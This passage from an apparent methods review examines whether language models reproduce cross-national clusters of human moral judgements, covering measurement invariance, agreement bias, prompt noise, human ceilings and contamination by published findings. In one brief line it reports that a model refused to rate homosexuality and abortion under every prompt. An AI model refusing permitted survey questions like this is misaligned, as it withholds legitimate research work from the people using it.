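Clusters of countries usually depend on average answers, so differences in intercepts can affect them. Suppose two countries are equally permissive, with a trait of 4 and a loading of 1, but the intercept for divorce is 0 in one and 1.5 in the other. Their average ratings will be 4 and 5.5, and an algorithm may separate them. Intercept differences can also create spurious clusters, because countries that share a language often share a questionnaire. If the Spanish wording raises ratings, it will raise them in all the Spanish-speaking countries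 in the survey.

According to Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, comparing raw averages of two-choice questions or ordered ratings requires strict invariance, which includes equal noise as well as equal intercepts. Moral Machine dilemmas are two-choice questions, and noise shrinks their scores. If attentive visitors in two countries both have an AMCE of 0.50 for sparing the young, but 10% of visitors click at random in one country and 20% in the other, the observed scores are 0.45 and 0.40, a gap equal to a quarter of the range across all countries.

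Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) dispute that country comparisons have to pass these tests. In *Non-invariance?*, they argue that countries often fail them for purely arithmetical reasons. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country with an average of m can have a variance of at most (10 − m) × (m − 1). The standard deviation can therefore reach 4.5 when the average is 5.5, but cannot exceed 2.1 when the average is 1.5. Where almost everyone condemns an act, answers vary too little to covary much with answers to other questions. The loadings will then differ from those in more divided countries, even if people everywhere understand the question in the same way.

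They also argue that failing the tests does little harm in practice, because the resulting indices still relate to other variables as theory predicts. This argument rests on the formative view of an index, in which the answers make up the index, much as prices make up a cost-of-living index, and need not correlate. The usual tests instead treat the answers as effects of a trait, which means the answers should correlate.

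Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, raise three objections:

- Welzel and colleagues don't give enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative, and they ignore how hard formative indices are to validate.
- Their point about averages near the end of a scale overlooks versions of factor analysis designed for ordered answers.
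- Using links with other variables as evidence of comparability is circular, because those links are informative only if the scores are already comparable.

The third objection is the most damaging. If people in rich countries tended to use higher numbers on rating scales, measured permissiveness would rise with national wealth, as theory predicts, even with people equally permissive everywhere. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the same general point in the title of their commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, although they share the concern about relying on a single test.

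*Against the Mainstream*, the response by Welzel's team to both critiques, gives a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that unequal averages on closed scales make the standard tests fail. This is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people understood the questions differently. It doesn't show that they understood them in the same way, and practical experience gives reason to doubt that they did. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls trying with Hermann Dülmer to test the survey's index of self-expression values across countries. The statistical models did not even produce a solution, because the questions behaved so differently from country to country.

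One part of this dispute affects cluster analysis less than it affects an index. Comparing profiles of 19 separate ratings doesn't require one trait to lie behind them, so the answers don't need equal loadings. But each question still has to mean the same thing in every country, and people have to use the scale in the same way. These requirements also apply under the formative view, just as a cost-of-living index is misleading if "bread" means a kilogram in one country and a pound in another.

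### Whether models can be tested for equivalence

Sühr and colleagues propose testing models the same way as human groups. Researchers would fit the equation to a sample of model answers and a sample of human answers, then check whether the loadings and intercepts differ. If they do, the questionnaire is flawed, or the trait works differently in models or doesn't exist in them.

It is hard to decide what counts as a respondent when studying a language model. Factor loadings depend on how answers vary together across respondents, and a single model has no obvious population of respondents. Researchers could use many models, many invented personas or repeated runs of one model, and each choice could produce different loadings. A comparison that fails with one kind of sample could therefore still succeed with another.

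Researchers who have tried this have had poor results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment that gave a personality questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points, and their answers did not fall into the five groups found in people. They still scored well on a common measure of reliability, because a model that agrees with everything answers very consistently.

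In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested a larger sample of 56 models. A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, explained 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, but moral ratings use the same kinds of scale. Sühr and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found that questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality do not transfer to models, because the scores did not predict the models' behaviour in other tasks.

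Asking each question in two opposite versions reveals a model's bias towards agreement. Suppose a model rates its agreement with both "Divorce is justifiable" and "Divorce is wrong" as 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Reversing the second answer gives 11 − 7 = 4, so the model's corrected position is (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, which is neutral. Its bias is 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 points.

Equivalence between people and models matters less for comparing clusters than for comparing scores. If a model adds 1.5 points to every rating for every country, its ratings will be too high but the distances between countries will be correct. Comparing clusters does require the bias to be the same for each country or language. A model that added 1.5 points in Korean and 0.5 in French would separate the two languages for a reason unrelated to morality.

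Translation effects are harder to identify in models than in people. *AIPsychoBench* (2025), a set of psychological scales in eight languages, starts from the observation that bilingual people typically get consistent results when they answer the same scale in two languages. If their results differ, the translation is a likely cause. A model's results may differ because of the translation or because of what the model learned in each language, and the second is what researchers want to study. The review of the 2023 experiment also reports deviations of 5% to 20% in models' scores between translated versions of the same item, but these could come from either cause or both.

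As a partial test, a researcher could describe the same two personas with known views, one strict and one permissive, in every language and ask the model to answer as each. If the strict persona gives divorce a 2 in French and a 4 in Korean, the model is probably using the scale differently in the two languages. The test could not cover the model's default answers, but it would reveal many problems with translations and number scales.

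### Reliability

A clustering cannot match another one reliably if it doesn't match itself when the researchers repeat the experiment. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models. For each model and question, they compared the noise in the answers with the spread between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

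σ_seed is the standard deviation across ten repetitions of one prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. Each of the 30 versions combined one of ten descriptions of an ordinary person with a neutral, friendly or combative tone.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. It moved another model by only 0.11. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion, the map's two plainly moral items, under every prompt.

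The 42% figure depends partly on the formula, which adds the two standard deviations and so assumes the worst case. If they are 0.4 and 0.8 and the spread between models is 1, the ratio is 1.2, but treating the two sources of noise as independent lowers it to √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89. On the other hand, the noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably underestimated, because the model was run at deterministic settings and showed no variation between repetitions.

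Nguyen and Ahmad divide the noise by σ_culture, which measures how far models differ from one another. A study that uses country prompts to cluster countries should instead divide it by how far the same model's answers differ between countries. If that ratio is near 1, much of the clustering will come from the wording of the prompts.

Noise also limits how high a correlation between human and model distances can be. If R_h is the reliability of the human distances and R_m that of the model's, then

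observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_h × R_m)

With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, even a model with exactly the right underlying pattern would reach a correlation of only 0.67.

### A human ceiling and a chance floor

Instruments for measuring human values can disagree with each other, and when they do, a model cannot match them all. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, met this problem while studying what values models attribute to people in pictures. They wanted to measure moral foundations with the World Values Survey, which was not designed to do so. They had three language models classify its 239 suitable questions by foundation and kept the 88 on which at least two models agreed. They then compared the resulting country averages with those from the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) in 15 countries.

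| Foundation | Survey questions | Correlation with MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 17 | 0.89 |
| Loyalty | 15 | 0.86 |
| Purity | 24 | 0.85 |
| Proportionality | 10 | −0.04 |
| Equality | 12 | −0.18 |
| Care | 10 | −0.52 |

If a model perfectly reproduced every country's MFQ-2 score for care, its scores would therefore have a correlation of −0.52 with the survey's care scores. Anyone who used only the survey would conclude that the model tended to reverse the differences between countries on care. Howard and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing only authority, loyalty and purity.

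The disagreement on the other three foundations doesn't necessarily mean that people's moral judgements change with the instrument. The survey has few questions about care, and those the models chose may measure something else, although human raters largely agreed with the models' classifications. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 15 countries. The 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to just below zero for care, and from about 0.6 to 0.95 for purity, where the correlation is clearly positive but its exact size is uncertain.

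Two ceilings on agreement are useful when comparing a model's clusters with human ones. The higher ceiling comes from a single instrument. Researchers randomly split each country's respondents into two halves, cluster the countries separately for each half, and compute the agreement between the two results. This shows how well anything could match the human clusters given the sampling error. The lower ceiling comes from comparing human results on two instruments, and it is the fairer standard when the model and the people answered different kinds of question. In the Moral Machine study, for example, with nine clusters, only 54% of countries fell in the cluster that matched their zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model whose clusters matched the map equally well would therefore be doing as well as clusters based on millions of human answers to the car dilemmas.

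At the other end is the agreement that a model could reach without any knowledge of moral judgements. Shuffling gives one estimate, provided that countries with a shared language move together if they share a profile. A stricter floor is the agreement that comes from grouping countries by physical distance alone. Researchers can then place a model between the two limits:

scaled agreement = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

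A model with an ARI of 0.20 has a scaled agreement of 0.33 if the floor is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.50. The same score would be excellent if the ARI between two human instruments were only 0.25, and poor if it were 0.90.

### Independence from published results

The Moral Machine results have appeared in a leading journal, in newspapers and on a public website, and the World Values Survey publishes its data. A model trained on such texts may reproduce the human clusters because its training data included descriptions of them. This doesn't matter when testing whether the model has information about how countries differ, but it does matter if researchers want to claim that the model inferred the similarities from ordinary writing in each language, or that it could predict clusters for questions nobody has asked yet.

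Jin and colleagues generated and translated their dilemmas for the study, and argue that the dilemmas were therefore new to the models. New wording prevents a model from reproducing a memorised answer to a particular dilemma, but the model could still have learned from published findings that Japanese visitors had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Its agreement with the human clusters could therefore come from those findings.

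Small changes to familiar questions can show how much a model's success depends on that familiarity. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. In one case, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". The study asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

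| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, altered | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, much more than any model did. They rated shaming the elder −2.94 and shaving him 0.48, while GPT-4o mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. Centaur did no better than Llama 3.1, although it is a version of that model further trained on about 10 million human responses in psychological experiments.

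Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording instead of similar meaning. Cases like the beard support this, but the fall in the correlations exaggerates the problem. The original scenarios were almost all clearly good or clearly bad. Rating every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would already give a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages, so the high correlation on those scenarios required little moral understanding. The altered versions include many acts that people rate near the middle and disagree about, which are harder for anyone to predict.

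All four models date from 2024 or earlier, or derive from one that does, so the size of the fall may differ in current models. The experiment also used only American raters and did not cluster countries. Researchers could extend its method by asking people in many countries both the published questions and altered versions, then checking whether a model's clusters match the human ones equally well on both. A good match on only the published questions would suggest that the model was relying on memorised material.

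A second safeguard is to use human data collected after the model's training ended. A third is to check whether the model matches the full human sample more closely than one half of the respondents matches the other. If it does, its training data may have included the published averages.

The human benchmark can also depend on language models. Howard and colleagues used language models to classify which survey questions measure authority or care. If a tested model applies these concepts in the same way as the classifying models, that similarity will account for part of its agreement with the benchmark. Howard and colleagues reduced this risk with checks by human raters.

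### A design that would meet the conditions

A study could meet these conditions with methods that already exist:

1. Choose about 40 countries, and fix the distance measure, the algorithm and the rules for choosing the number of clusters before collecting any data.
2. Write 20 moral questions, half of them from an established survey and half new, each in two opposite versions. Put them to about 1,000 people per country, test them for equivalence, and keep the answers unpublished until the models have answered.
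3. Ask the same people a second set of moral questions, such as the MFQ-2, to provide a human ceiling.
4. To test what several models know, name each country in a prompt in one language and ask what share of its people would choose each answer.
5. To test their defaults, name no country and use only languages spoken mainly in one of the countries, with at least two independent translations.
6. Vary the wording and the order of the options, report refusals, and compare the resulting noise with the spread between countries.
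7. Cluster people and models over the same countries and questions, with raw and with standardised scores. Report the agreement between clusters and the correlation between distances, together with the floor and the ceiling.

The human survey would be the most expensive part. Researchers who cannot afford it can use existing data, but they have to limit their conclusions depending on which conditions the data do not meet.

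| Condition that fails | Conclusion that is lost | Conclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | The model's languages group as countries do | The model's answers differ between languages |
| Same questions and procedure | Low agreement reflects different moral judgements | The model's profiles form certain groups on its own questions |
| Equivalence between countries in the survey | The human clusters reflect moral judgements alone | The model does or doesn't reproduce the survey's answers, errors included |
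| Equivalence between people and the model | The model's ratings are a certain distance from people's | The distances between countries are similar, if the model's bias is the same for all of them |
| Reliability | A particular country is in the right or wrong cluster | Contrasts much larger than the noise |
| Independence | The model worked out the similarities from ordinary text | The model can reproduce known groups |

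Noise, different questions and most mapping errors lower the agreement score and hide a real resemblance, so they weaken a negative result more than a positive one. Vida and colleagues' finding that no model reproduced the human clusters is open to this doubt. Shared language profiles and exposure to published results raise the score, creating a resemblance that may not be real. A high score from a study with either problem would therefore need a second test, but a low score would be more convincing than usual because both problems push scores up.
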